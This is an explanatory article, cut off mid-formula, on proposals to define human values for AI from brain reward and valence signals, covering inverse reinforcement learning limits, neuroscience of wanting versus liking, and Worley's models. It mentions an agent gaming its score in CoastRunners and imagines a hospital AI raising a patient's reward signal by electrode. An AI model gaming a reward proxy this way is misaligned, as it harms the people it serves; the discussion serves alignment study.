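# Grounding human values in brain states: from neural reward and valence to what people want in the world

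## The question and the ideas it rests on

Grounding human values in brain states is an approach to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want. Its supporters hope to use something measurable in the brain to tell an AI what people value, whereas most other methods start from what people do, choose or say. Suppose an AI looks after a patient who is recovering from surgery. It can read the patient's reward signal, meaning brain activity that strengthens or weakens the behaviour and thoughts that came before it. The signal rises when the pain eases, when a daughter visits, or when lunch is better than expected. The AI has to decide what to do for the patient, and it controls the drug pump, the visiting hours, the kitchen orders and an electrode that can stimulate the cells behind the signal.

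An engineer could make the signal itself the AI's goal with a one-line instruction to keep it as high as possible for as long as possible. This is attractive because the signal comes only from the patient, it is there even when the patient cannot speak, and nobody has to agree on a theory of the good life before the AI starts work. But the electrode will probably raise the signal more than the daughter does, and people disagree over whether that is a detail to fix or a flaw in the whole idea.

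### Goals, rewards and world models

The one-line instruction is a value specification, meaning a statement of what an AI should bring about that is precise enough for the AI to optimise or learn from. "Look after the patient" is not precise enough. A nurse would know what to do with it, and current language models would do a fair job, but both rely on a great deal that the sentence leaves out, such as whether to wake someone for a pill. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* opens with an early attempt at the same problem, a command on old Symbolics computers called DWIM ("Do What I Mean"). Users typed it after an error, and the machine guessed what they had meant, often correctly.

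Longer instructions help only to a point because, as Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, nobody can list in advance every use and output of a general-purpose model. A specification therefore has to cover cases that its writers never thought of. A brain-based specification, one whose basic quantity is a state or signal of human brains, would do this by evaluating any new case by its effect on that state or signal. The main rival is behaviour-based value learning, which infers what people value from what they do, choose or say.

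The one-line instruction also has the form that reinforcement learning uses. In this kind of machine learning, an agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and becomes more likely to take actions that lead to more reward. A reward function *R* assigns a reward to each combination of situation and action. The agent's policy, usually written π, is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. Training searches for a policy that yields as much reward as possible over time.

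People learn in a partly similar way, and this similarity led to the idea of using the brain's own reward. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI of work by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, gives the example of someone who tells a joke and sees a friend smile. The joke-teller's reward centre becomes active, and the thoughts that led to the joke grow stronger. Reward also differs by species. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* suggests that beavers might have innate reward signals for picking up sticks. It uses such differences to explain why squirrels learn to bury nuts while humans learn social deception, although the learning parts of their brains have much the same structure. "Reward" can therefore mean a number in a computer or an event in a brain, and the proposal is to use the brain event as the computer's reward number.

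An agent that plans also needs a world model, its internal representation of what exists and how it behaves. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) uses a minimal mathematical version consisting of a set of possible states, a set of actions, a starting state, and the probability of each next state given the present state and action. It does not rank the states. The hospital AI's world model would include the fact that too much morphine slows breathing, but the reward function would specify whether slow breathing is bad. The patient also has a world model, which may be wrong.

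Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that optimising a measure tends to break its link to what it measured. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a well-known case from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The designers wanted a boat that finished the course but rewarded the agent for its score. The agent found a bug that let it score highly by crashing round in circles, and it never finished. In the hospital, the patient's signal was a decent measure of how things were going as long as its usual causes were visits, meals and relief from pain. An AI that searches through everything it could do to the signal is not restricted to those causes.

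### What behaviour leaves open

Although the signal is easy to abuse, it may still help the AI because behaviour depends on a person's beliefs and mistakes as well as their values. A patient who pushes away a cup may dislike the drink, may wrongly believe that it contains a drug, or may have reached for the water and misjudged the distance. An AI meant to serve the patient's values has to distinguish these cases, and it can't do that just by seeing the cup pushed away.

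The standard technical attempt is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from a person's behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning learns behaviour from a reward function. This inference requires an assumption about how well the person pursues the reward. The usual assumption is either that people choose the best action or that they choose better actions more often, with random mistakes. But people also make systematic mistakes, and a method that assumes all mistakes are random will treat a repeated mistake as a preference.

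Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an AI cannot learn both a person's errors and their values from observation alone. They describe a person as a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns the reward function into a policy and so contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. The AI sees only the resulting policy, π = *p*(*R*). Even if it knows this policy perfectly, and so can predict every action in every situation, it cannot work out which *p* and *R* produced it.

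In a small version set in the hospital, a nurse offers the patient a sedative every evening, and the patient always declines. The three patients described next would all do this.

| Patient | Reward for declining | Reward for accepting | Behaviour | What an AI serving this reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the option with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Declines | Withhold the sedative |
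| Anti-rational: takes the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Declines | Give the sedative |
| No goal: declines whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Declines | Anything, since no outcome is better |

Observing more evenings will not help, because the three patients always behave the same way. They are also not the only possibilities. For any reward function and any behaviour, some planner produces that behaviour given that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward and simply output the behaviour.

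The paper shows that, surprisingly, the usual scientific preference for the simplest explanation that fits does not solve this problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the thing. Any pair that fits the behaviour also generates it when the planner is run on the reward, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. But a few lines of code turn the behaviour into any of the three pairs in the table, so all three are close to the minimum. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward also adds only a few symbols, so whatever the patient's true reward function is, its exact opposite comes with a planner that is about as simple and fits equally well.

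A realistic account of a person, meanwhile, is probably long. It has to include how strong each bias is, for instance why irrelevant numbers seem to shift what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. If so, a preference for simplicity favours the silly explanations over the sensible one. This is a conjecture supported by qualitative arguments, whereas the results about the degenerate pairs and the minus sign are proven, given a reasonable choice of programming language. The minus sign is the most serious problem even if the conjecture is wrong, because an AI that cannot tell *R* from −*R* cannot tell helping from thwarting.

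Playing safe does not get the AI out of this. Define the regret of a policy as the gap between the most reward anyone could have collected and the reward the policy does collect. Armstrong and Mindermann take over a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues: for any policy π that the AI adopts, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the worst regret possible for any policy and any reward function. In symbols,

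max over *R* of Reg(π, *R*) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and *R* of Reg(π′, *R*).

With every reward function still in play, there is no cautious policy that does tolerably under all of them.

People regularly work out what others want, and they mostly agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, which are premises about what counts as a value or an error that observation alone cannot establish. These assumptions can seem too obvious to mention. A commenter on Armstrong's blog version of the argument objected that he or she had picked up a kitchen knife that morning and made a sandwich rather than stabbing anyone, which ruled out the anti-rational reading. That objection relies on the assumption that people mostly go for what they want. Armstrong replied that ruling out a handful of absurd candidates is easy, but a vast number remain, many of them simpler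 than the right one, and adding enough examples to exclude them all would amount to writing the person's reward function by hand. The commenter was not persuaded that the examples leave so much undetermined, and the theorem does not measure how many assumptions would be enough.

### Whether looking inside the brain helps

Armstrong argues that a person's behaviour and internal wiring don't by themselves determine what the person values. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* illustrates this with an agent whose complete program is known. The agent presses button B(0). If an outsider presses button X, the agent switches to pressing B(1), and another press of X switches it back. After many turns it shuts off. This program is compatible with three accounts of what the agent wants. It may want B(0) pressed, in which case X is coercive brain surgery. It may have wanted B(1) pressed all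 along, in which case X frees it from a tiresome social obligation. Or X may change which button gives it pleasure, in which case it does what it wants throughout.

One commenter objected that the puzzle leaves out biology. If pressing X lowers the agent's evolutionary fitness, the commenter argued, then X has damaged the agent, and its earlier behaviour is the better guide to its values. This argument settles the matter only if what is good for an agent is whatever serves its fitness. Armstrong and Mindermann reject that premise for humans, whose goals certainly differ from what evolution selects for.

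So brain data do not remove the need for normative assumptions, but they might allow better ones. G Gordon Worley III, who has written at length on grounding values in the brain, argues this in the comments on a follow-up post, *Values, Valence, and Alignment*. A commenter had argued that the approach has much the same philosophical problems as learning from behaviour. Worley answered that someone who watches only from outside has to make very large assumptions to learn anything about values, and that a good model of the brain's machinery would permit "smaller" ones. That is plausible for some questions. For example, a scan might show that the patient failed to recognise the cup, and then nobody has to guess about the mistake. It is less clear for the assumption that matters most here, that a high signal means things are going well for the patient. That assumption is short to state, but it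 favours using the electrode to raise the signal.

Goodhart's law gives another reason to study the processes that generate values instead of inferring values from their effects. Worley (2020), in *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1*, expects a powerful optimiser to exploit any gap between a measure and its target, and wants to narrow that gap by modelling those processes. Rohin Shah, reviewing the agenda for the Alignment Newsletter, doubted that this makes the job easier, because evolution generated humans and humans are much easier to model than evolution is. Worley agreed that the generating process is harder to model but kept the plan, betting that methods like the current ones will not produce aligned AI. Shah also objected that Worley had asserted the strength of Goodhart effects without arguing for it. That objection seems fair within the thread, though Worley pointed to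 a fuller case made elsewhere.

### The 2019 exchange

Worley had proposed that the brain is a hierarchy of control systems that work to reduce errors in their own predictions, and that human values come down to reducing those errors. The dispute took its present shape in a 2019 online discussion of that proposal. A commenter replied that people want things to happen in the world, not a certain brain state. Unless the AI is to intervene directly on brains, the commenter argued, it takes extra work to turn a rating of brain states into a goal about outcomes. The AI has to learn which changes in the world make up the normal human context in which the rating applies. It should not conclude that everyone wants heroin, so nobody can apply a description of that context without judging what is good or what someone wants. Those judgements may have to come from human behaviour, the source that the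 proposal was supposed to replace. The AI must therefore work out what brain states refer to in the outside world, which the commenter compared to translation. The commenter also worried that a grounding in the brain might not treat people's views on what they ought to want on a par with a taste for good food, whereas learning from behaviour does. Still, the commenter came away thinking better of grounding human liking in brain physiology, so long as the AI uses the information indirectly. Worley answered that all these concerns must be computed somewhere, and that this happens in human brains, so a grounding in the brain leaves nothing out.

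## What reward and valence signals in the brain are

Worley may be right that brains compute everything people care about, but an AI that reads brains would need to know which of the many quantities in them to treat as the measure of value. Researchers have proposed several, and most of them are called "reward." A good meal probably raises them all, so the differences matter mainly in unusual cases, which an AI could create if it controlled a drug pump and an electrode.

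### Surprise and bodily need

In the hospital example, the patient's signal rose when lunch was better than expected. That is a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected:

δ = *r* − *V*

Here *r* is the reward received, *V* is the reward expected and δ is the error. Learning then moves the expectation part of the way towards what happened:

new *V* = *V* + αδ

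The learning rate, α, is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a good lunch is worth 10, the patient arrives with no expectations, α is 0.5, and the kitchen forgets the tray on the third day.

| Day | Expected (*V*) | Received (*r*) | Error (δ) | New expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 10 | +10 | 5 |
| Tuesday | 5 | 10 | +5 | 7.5 |
| Wednesday | 7.5 | 0 | −7.5 | 3.75 |

Monday's and Tuesday's lunches are equally good, but Tuesday's produces half the error. After another week of reliable lunches the error would be close to zero. Fuller versions of the formula also count the rewards that the patient now expects later:

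δ = *r* + γ*V*(next moment) − *V*(this moment)

The discount factor, γ, makes distant rewards count for less. With this extra term, the error moves to the earliest surprising sign of lunch. Once the patient has learned that the sound of the trolley means lunch, the positive error occurs at the sound, and almost none occurs when the tray arrives.

Many neuroscientists take the firing of dopamine cells in the midbrain to be a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward a person receives and the reward they expected. This makes sense as a teaching signal, because there is nothing to learn from a lunch that was as good as expected. But it is a poor measure of how well the person's life is going. An AI with the goal of keeping the firing high would do better by providing unpredictable lunches than consistently good ones.

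The obvious fix is to use *r* itself, and that requires an account of where *r* comes from. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define it as the reduction of a bodily need. They describe the body by a list of regulated variables, such as glucose and temperature, each with a setpoint. The "drive" is the overall distance from the setpoints,

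*D*(*H*) = (Σ |*hᵢ*\* − *hᵢ*|ⁿ)^(1/*m*),

where *hᵢ* is the present level of variable *i*, *hᵢ*\* is its setpoint, and *n* and *m* are parameters that shape the curve. The reward of an outcome is the drop in drive that it causes:

*r* = *D*(before) − *D*(after)

With *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, a patient who is three units short of water has a drive of 9. A glass of water that supplies one unit lowers the drive to 4, so its reward is 5. If the patient is only one unit short, the same glass has a reward of 1, and if the patient isn't short at all, it has a reward of −1. One need can also reduce the reward of meeting another. A snack that takes the patient from two units short of food to one has a reward of 3, but only about 0.8 if the patient is also three units short of water.

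Keramati and Gutkin prove that, in this model, the behaviour that collects the most reward also keeps the body nearest its setpoints, provided the animal discounts future rewards. Without discounting, the reward lost by moving away from a setpoint equals the reward gained by returning, so total reward depends only on the start and end states. An animal that starved for a week and then ate until it recovered would collect the same total reward as one that ate regularly.

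The model also reproduces some behaviour that simpler accounts of need do not explain. In an older experiment, animals received a daily alcohol injection just after a cue. Alcohol lowers body temperature, but the drop faded over eight days, and when the cue came without alcohol, the animals' temperature rose above normal. A simulated learner designed only to reduce drive also learned to raise its temperature in response to the cue, before the alcohol could lower it.

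This definition of reward is the most attractive one for an engineer because it doesn't refer to pleasure or choice. Its weakness is that it covers only variables with a setpoint. A daughter's visit doesn't count as a reward unless somebody adds a variable for company and decides its setpoint. Even with food, the brain has to estimate the effect on the body from taste and smell before digestion starts. Keramati and Gutkin use errors in that estimate to explain why people overeat very tasty food.

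### Evidence for a common currency

People choose between visits, sleep and pudding, so something in the brain must decide between them. Levy and Glimcher (2012), in *The root of all value*, start from the economists' observation that people choose as if they had put all their options on one scale. They conclude that a few brain areas encode value on a common scale, chiefly a part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), low in the middle of the frontal lobe.

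There is also a theoretical argument for a common currency, which Sripada (2026) calls "How else?" in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*. With a hundred goods, a brain that stored a separate exchange rate for every pair would need 4,950 rates, and would have to revise 99 of them whenever one good changed in value. Storing one value per good would take only 100 numbers, with one to revise after such a change.

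The largest body of evidence comes from functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. Bartra, McGuire and Kable (2013), in *The valuation system*, pooled 206 such studies with 3,857 participants. For each point in the brain, they worked out what share of the studies reported an effect within 10 millimetres, and compared this with what random placement would give. They then looked for places that passed five tests:

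- reports of activity rising with value clustered there more densely than reports of activity falling with value;
- activity rose with value while people were considering a choice;
- it rose with value when they received the outcome;
- it did so for money;
- it did so for direct pleasures such as juice, smells and music.

Two regions passed all five tests: the vmPFC and the ventral striatum, a structure deep in the forebrain. This is good evidence that the same regions take part in valuing very different things, but weaker evidence that value can be read from them as a single number. The method measures where effects cluster, not how large they are, and even at the spot in the striatum where studies reported positive effects most often, only 42% of the studies with such effects reported one.

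Eleven studies also reported higher activity for worse prospects while people waited for a chance to win money or avoid losing it, and nine of them found this in the same part of the striatum. An AI that treated high activity there as a good sign would sometimes reward dread. Bartra and colleagues left out studies of physical pain and drug rewards because each has a large literature of its own. That was reasonable for their purpose, but pain and drugs are the cases people argue about when they discuss wiring an AI to the brain.

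Later work mostly confirms the regions but adds complications. Combining many kinds of task may obscure which regions track value, so *Economic value in the Brain* (Newton-Fenner, Hewitt and colleagues, 2023) included only studies that used a particular auction. In it, people name the most they would pay for something, a random draw sets the price, and they buy only if their bid covers it, so their best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to them. Across 24 studies with 731 participants, the ventral striatum was again more active for things people would pay more for, as were parts of the right frontal cortex.

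In *Common Sense in Choice*, Shuster and Levy (2018) had people choose between a safe option and a lottery that they either saw or heard. The front part of the vmPFC tracked value in both cases, and a program could use the brain patterns from seen lotteries to decode the value of heard ones. Visual and auditory cortex also tracked value, but each only for its own sense. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* reports that part of the vmPFC and the neighbouring orbitofrontal cortex tracks the rate at which a person trades money for a look at attractive faces. Defenders of the common currency often cite this finding, though the paper itself questions the idea.

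Researchers have recently disputed whether choosing requires assigning values to the options. Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv, whose criticisms Sripada answers, point to learning methods that adjust the probability of each action directly. A player who learns rock, paper, scissors this way ends up choosing each move with probability one third, but those probabilities don't give the value of any move. Sripada replies that the total reward from each round raises or lowers the probabilities, so learning uses a common currency even if the player doesn't consult it when choosing. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it is less help to somebody who hopes to read values from a brain, because it allows that the brain may not represent them at the moment of choice.

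### Whether valence is one thing

Sripada defines value by its role in choosing and sets aside its links with pleasure. Valence is closer to feeling. The philosopher Peter Carruthers uses the word for the pleasant or unpleasant side of pains, pleasures, emotions, moods and felt desires. In *Valence and Value* (2018), he argues that valence is a single natural kind, a category whose members belong together because of how the world is, as samples of gold do, and not just for people's convenience.

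In *Valence*, another philosopher, Luca Barlassina, sums up three arguments that all experiences are pleasant or unpleasant in the same way. A single brain network underlies valence, whether it comes from sex or money, sight or imagination. The same treatment can change the valence of very different experiences, as paracetamol does for physical and social pain. And if valence is the same kind of thing in all experiences, people can use it to choose between, say, a meal and a book.

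Carruthers (2023), in *On Valence*, adds that most affective states begin with an appraisal of something as good or bad for the creature, arouse the body, prepare a movement and carry valence. Valence then affects choice, directs attention and drives learning. When an outcome is more pleasant than expected, an error signal raises the value the brain attaches to outcomes of that sort. Valence thus corresponds roughly to *r* in the earlier formula for prediction error, the quantity that is compared with expectation, rather than to the error itself.

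Carruthers also concedes that largely separate brain networks process positive and negative valence, so the two do not lie on one line with a zero in the middle. People can still weigh a pleasure against a pain, and Carruthers therefore prefers "common scale" to "common currency". But an engineer who wanted a single measure running from misery to joy would have to build it from two signals and justify how much weight each one gets.

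*Is valence a unitary and amodal natural kind?* (2026), a conference abstract, goes further and rejects the view that valence is a single kind. It cites evidence that most of the neural responses associated with pleasant and unpleasant tastes are not shared with those for pictures. It hypothesizes that what looks like general valence in the vmPFC and striatum is value, the abstract quantity used in choosing, and that researchers have confused value with how experiences feel because both recruit the same regions. If this is right, the brain scans in the first of Carruthers's three reasons are evidence for a common currency rather than a common feeling. However, overlapping activity in a scanner is consistent with both views.

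Even people who agree that valence is one thing disagree over what it is about. Carruthers holds that it represents value, so a hiker's fear of an approaching grizzly bear represents the bear's approach as bad. Barlassina thinks that an unpleasant experience is a command about itself, "Less of me!" He argues, for example, that people whose mouths burn from a hot pepper drink milk even though they know the pepper has done no damage, so they seem to want to stop the sensation itself. Carruthers answers that valence reliably carries information about what is good or bad for the creature, which explains why evolution kept it, so it must at least represent value even if it is also a command.

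An AI that could sedate a hiker frightened by a bear would need to know what the fear is about. If it is about the bear, the AI should do something about the bear, but if it is about the fear itself, a sedative is enough. Carruthers warns that if valence drives all decisions, Barlassina's view implies that people are hedonists who act only to get certain experiences. Barlassina avoids this result by denying that most motivation comes from valence.

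### Wanting without liking

The strongest evidence against a single signal comes from the neuroscientist Kent Berridge and colleagues, who distinguish liking something (taking pleasure in it) from wanting it (being drawn to it). Rats can't report either, so the experimenters infer both from behaviour. Rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws when they like a taste, and gape when they dislike it. When they want a reward, they approach it, work for it, and try to nibble even a metal object that has come to signal food.

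Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, reviewed the literature and tested rats after depleting their dopamine. They concluded that dopamine gives things "incentive salience", their term for the quality that makes a thing wanted, and that it produces neither pleasure nor the learning of rewards. This contradicts the view that dopamine is a prediction error, so researchers disagree about what the best-known reward signal is. Animals can also like something without wanting it. Barlassina describes studies of rats with damage to the central amygdala, a region deep in the temporal lobe. Such rats refused all but very weak salt solutions, but their faces still showed pleasure at salt.

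Wanting depends on the state of the body as well as on past experience. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, a 2018 review by Berridge, traces this idea to the psychologist Frederick Toates, who proposed in the 1980s that a learned cue for food attracts an animal more strongly when it is hungry. His proposal leaves open whether the animal must first learn how valuable the food is during hunger.

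Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested this with salt. They gave 12 rats a solution about three times as salty as seawater through a tube into the mouth, each time just after a metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound. A second lever, on the opposite wall, was followed by sugar water, and a third by nothing. The rats learned to turn away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall. After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters gave the rats injections that made them crave sodium for the first time in their lives. The next day they presented the levers again, at first without salt.

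The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, and within seconds they were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it. They pressed it over 1,000% more than on any earlier day. Their interest in the sugar lever did not change, and they still ignored the lever paired with nothing. Some days later, when their sodium was back to normal, they were much less drawn to the salt lever, although they had not tasted the strong solution in the meantime.

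A simple prediction-error learner cannot do this. It bases the lever's value on past tastings, all unpleasant, so that value would rise only after new, pleasant ones. Robinson and Berridge therefore add a term, log κ, to the learned value to represent the current state of the brain and body. In the state in which the rats were trained, κ is 1 and log κ is 0, so the learned value is unchanged. If the learned value is −3 and the craving raises log κ to 5, the lever's pull immediately becomes +2.

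The homeostatic model explains responses to the taste itself well. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the model to sodium, where the reward of salt is negative at the setpoint and positive when the body is short of sodium. But explaining the response to the lever also requires the learner to predict how a new bodily state will change the value of a familiar outcome.

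The experiment separates wanting from learned value more clearly than it separates wanting from liking. Over 80% of the rats also made liking faces near the end of the lever's presentation, before they had any salt. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, who developed the formula with κ in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009), expect salt craving to raise both wanting and liking. Robinson and Berridge also mention older studies in which salt-deprived rats did not take actions that would get them salt until they had tasted it again. So a rat can apparently be drawn to a sign of salt without being willing to work for salt.

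There is also evidence against equating wanting with dopamine. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that shutting down the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, reduced rats' motivation for salt, but blocking only the dopamine receptors there did not affect their appetite for it.

### Attraction to a painful object

To separate wanting from liking more cleanly, an experiment needs something that is wanted but plainly not liked. Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020), in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, made rats want an electrified rod. They made cells in the central amygdala sensitive to light and shone a laser on them whenever the rat came within two centimetres of the rod. Touching the rod gave a shock of 0.2 to 0.5 milliamps. Control rats, whose cells did not respond to the laser, touched the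 rod once or twice, then kept away and often tried to bury it.

The stimulated rats took an average of five shocks on the first day, seven on the second and eight on the third, in 20-minute sessions. They flinched at each shock just as the controls did, but returned to the rod within seconds or minutes. Many chewed it. When the experimenters put a barrier in the way, all five rats they tested climbed over it, about five times each. The rats also poked their noses into a hole to hear a sound that had accompanied their encounters with the rod, over 300% more than they did for a sound from their home cage.

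To test whether the rats put up with shocks simply because the laser was pleasant, Warlow and colleagues offered it alone. Only 7 of 29 rats worked hard for it. The laser also did not make a harmless copy of the rod attractive. The rats' flinching is evidence against the stimulation having dulled the pain. So is a test with inescapable shocks, in which the same stimulation made rats freeze more at a tone that predicted the shocks. The experimenters concede that some rats may have had partial pain relief in the mouth.

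They call the result the strongest demonstration so far of wanting with no liking at all. It is strong, but the evidence that liking was absent is indirect, because taste tests can't measure liking for a metal rod. That evidence is the rats' flinching and an earlier finding that the stimulation did not increase facial expressions of liking for sugar. The researchers also doubt that the rats wanted to be hurt. The animals sniffed closely and sometimes held a paw back, as if the rod fascinated them and they put up with the shock.

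In *Wanting what hurts*, Nguyen and Berridge (2025) repeated the experiment with more rats and narrowed down the cells responsible. Stimulated rats took about 14 shocks a day, compared with 1.75 for controls. Stimulating only the amygdala cells that carry one type of dopamine receptor, D1, had as strong an effect as stimulating cells of all types. The attraction fell to less than a quarter when the laser was off and returned when the laser was turned back on.

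The new data also weaken one argument from 2020. This time about 60% of the stimulated rats worked for the laser alone, so it was rewarding in itself for more of them than it had seemed in 2020. The rats that didn't work for the laser alone were still strongly drawn to the rod. When the laser acted on cells of all types, they received about 14 shocks a day, compared with 17 for the others. That difference was not statistically significant, but the groups were small, and the laser's own appeal may well add to the rod's attraction.

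### How the choice of signal changes what a person wants

Suppose the hospital patient has become short of sodium, and today's trolley has the same salty broth that tasted disgusting yesterday. If the patient's brain works like the rats' brains, an AI would reach different conclusions about the broth depending on which brain signal it follows.

| Signal | Its likely state as the broth arrives | What an AI serving it would do |
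|---|---|---|
| Learned value | Low, because earlier tastings were bad | Send the broth back |
| Reduction of bodily need | High until sodium is back to normal | Serve it, then stop |
| Wanting | High at the sight of the bowl | Serve it, or just keep the bowl in view |
| Liking | Probably rising, and high at the first spoonful | Serve it for as long as it pleases |
| Prediction error | High at the first good spoonful, then shrinking | Serve it once, then find another surprise |

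Most of these lead to a bowl of broth, which a sensible nurse would probably bring too. The shock rod is a harder case because wanting and liking call for different actions. An AI that acted on a rat's wanting would leave the laser on and keep the rod within reach. It could not spare the rat by turning off the shocks, because a rod without shocks did not attract the rats. An AI that acted on liking would take the rod away. The brain recordings are the same in both cases, so the engineer who picks the signal has already made a normative assumption about what is good for the rat. Most people would go by the rat's flinch and remove the rod, because they already think that pain is bad for rats.

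## Proposals to define human values from brain signals

An engineer who has picked a signal still has to decide what the AI should do with it. There are three options, and people who propose to ground values in the brain often mean different ones.

- **As a goal.** The AI reads the patient's signal and acts to make it as high as possible.
- **As data.** The AI uses the signal, along with what the patient does and says, to work out what the patient values. It then pursues those things, such as visits or relief from pain, and not the signal.
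- **As a template.** The engineer studies how human drives work and gives the AI a reward function of its own with a similar design. Nobody has to measure the patient's brain at all.

Suppose the recording equipment has a fault and reads too high whenever the lights are on. An AI whose goal is the signal will leave the lights on all night. An AI that uses the signal as data will overestimate how much the patient likes light, but it can correct the mistake when the patient asks for the lamp to go off. An AI built on a template isn't connected to the patient, so the fault can't affect it. But if the engineer misunderstood how human drives work, the AI's goals will include that mistake.

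### Good and bad as signals of control

Worley's 2019 proposal treats the brain as a hierarchy of many control systems that, like thermostats, each work to bring their input closer to a set point. In Worley's first model, each system predicts its own input and sends a signal up the hierarchy. The signal is positive when the prediction error is small, negative when the error is large, and neutral when the system has too little information. In this model, people use the words "good", "bad" and "neutral" to describe their experience of these signals.

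In Worley's model, every prediction error is bad unless something makes up for it, even the error produced by a lunch that is better than expected. This differs from the reward prediction error in the previous section, where the same lunch would produce a positive error, which counts as good.

Worley thought the model explained why hard-to-predict people seem creepy, why familiar things feel good and why people feel a loss when those things change. It was also simple, and it fitted Worley's experience of meditation, in which every sensation seemed to come with a positive, negative or neutral feeling. Its appeal for AI was that an engineer with the right model would have to infer very little and could go wrong only in measuring neural activity. Worley admitted that the explanations could be just-so stories, which are easy to invent for a theory this flexible.

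One difficulty is that the best way to avoid surprise is to stay in a dark, quiet room. Worley answered that some predictions update slowly or never. If a person's brain permanently "predicts" a full stomach, the error will grow while they stay in the room, and they will eventually leave to find food.

A commenter objected that agents often gain from seeking surprise. Reinforcement learning engineers have found it useful to reward agents for reaching unpredictable states, because the agents then explore and learn more. Evolution may well have done the same and is unlikely to have done the opposite. The commenter also thought it was easy to overestimate people's love of the familiar, because any agent that knows its surroundings well will repeat what has worked before, whatever its goals. For example, someone who eats the same five dishes may simply like them.

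Worley replied that one control system could track how many errors the others signal and send its own bad signal, felt as restlessness, when there are too few. The commenter doubted that this would work, because every other part of the brain would be working to reduce error and this one part would have to override them. The commenter guessed instead that curiosity depends on how fast errors are shrinking. That would explain why people are bored by television static, which they can't learn to predict, and by patterns they have already mastered, but not by music that keeps setting up expectations and breaking them. This seems the better account of curiosity, and it doesn't require surprise to be bad in itself.

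The commenter also pointed out that wanting something has different effects from predicting it. A patient who predicts that a daughter will visit at three o'clock plans the afternoon around the visit and stops considering other possibilities, whereas a patient who wants her to visit thinks about everything that might prevent it and phones to make sure she is coming. It is also unclear how a fixed prediction would lead to action. If one part of a predicting network always gives the same output, the parts that receive it learn to ignore it because it carries no new information. They do not start changing the world to make it true. Worley expected the fixed parts of the brain to have more influence than this because of their position in the network. Another participant compared them to a committee whose members, such as hunger, object to plans that would harm their interests, but nobody explained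 how the fixed parts would gain this influence over decisions.

To end the confusion, a third commenter suggested calling people's picture of the future a prediction if they adjust it to fit the world, and an intention if they adjust the world to fit it. Worley agreed to use "set point" instead of "prediction" and conceded that the theory was starting to look like one of ordinary control systems that keep things steady.

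That made the theory more believable but less useful to an engineer. Minimising prediction error was supposed to be a single aim from which all human values followed. If brains instead reduce the distance from set points, an AI needs to know what the set points are. There might be one each for blood sugar, company and variety, but the theory does not list them. Keramati and Gutkin's model of bodily need does not list them either.

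### Values as a sum of valence signals

In *Values, Valence, and Alignment*, Worley dropped the emphasis on prediction but kept the claim that values come from valence. Worley uses "valence" to mean a feedback signal that makes parts of the brain do more or less of something, and contrasts three accounts of how valence relates to value.

Carruthers holds the representational account, on which valence represents things as good or bad without using concepts. He compares this to an animal's sense of number. An animal can tell about thirty dots from forty, though not from thirty-five, without having a concept of thirty. Similarly, pain can represent something as bad to a creature that has no concept of badness. On the hedonic account, valence is value itself rather than a representation of it. Worley proposes a third, constructive account, on which the brain builds values by combining valence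 signals from many control systems. On his account, what people call their values is the experience of this process.

An AI would have to treat the valence signal differently under each account. If valence represents value, the signal can be wrong, just as an animal can misjudge the number of dots, so the AI should check it against other evidence. If valence is value, there is nothing for the signal to be wrong about. On the constructive account, a single signal can mislead, but the AI has only the combined total to check it against.

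Worley objects that Carruthers explains a simple thing, a signal, in terms of a more complicated one, real value. This is not a strong objection, because a smoke alarm's beep is much simpler than a fire but still carries information about it. Worley argues more persuasively that the hedonic account leaves no room for the brain to compute anything between valence and value. Worley calls the whole argument a sketch and accepts that a complete one would have to deal with the cases Carruthers discusses.

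Some passages that Worley quotes from Carruthers are awkward for the constructive account. Believing that something is good can make people experience it as good, which is how placebos affect pleasure and pain. So judgements of value can produce valence as well as result from it. Worley could answer that earlier valence produced those judgements, but the AI would then have to trace the history of a person's beliefs. Carruthers also says that once a person has adopted a goal, it can lead to action without support from their current feelings. A patient who has resolved to walk the corridor every morning may get up with no pleasant feeling about it, and an AI that considered only the patient's valence that morning might suggest staying in bed.

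The formal model assumes that the constructive account is right. It has these parts:

- *H* is a human, *X* is the set of all possible states of the world, and *x* is one of them.
- *H*(*x*) is the state *x* as the person perceives it, and *H*(*X*) is the set of all states as the person perceives them.
- Υ is the set of the brain's valence functions. Each function υ takes a perceived state and gives a real number: υ: *H*(*x*) → ℝ.
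- α is an aggregation function, which turns the outputs of all the valence functions into one number: α: ℝ^Υ → ℝ.

Together they give the person's preference function,

π(*x*) = α ∘ Υ ∘ *H*(*x*),

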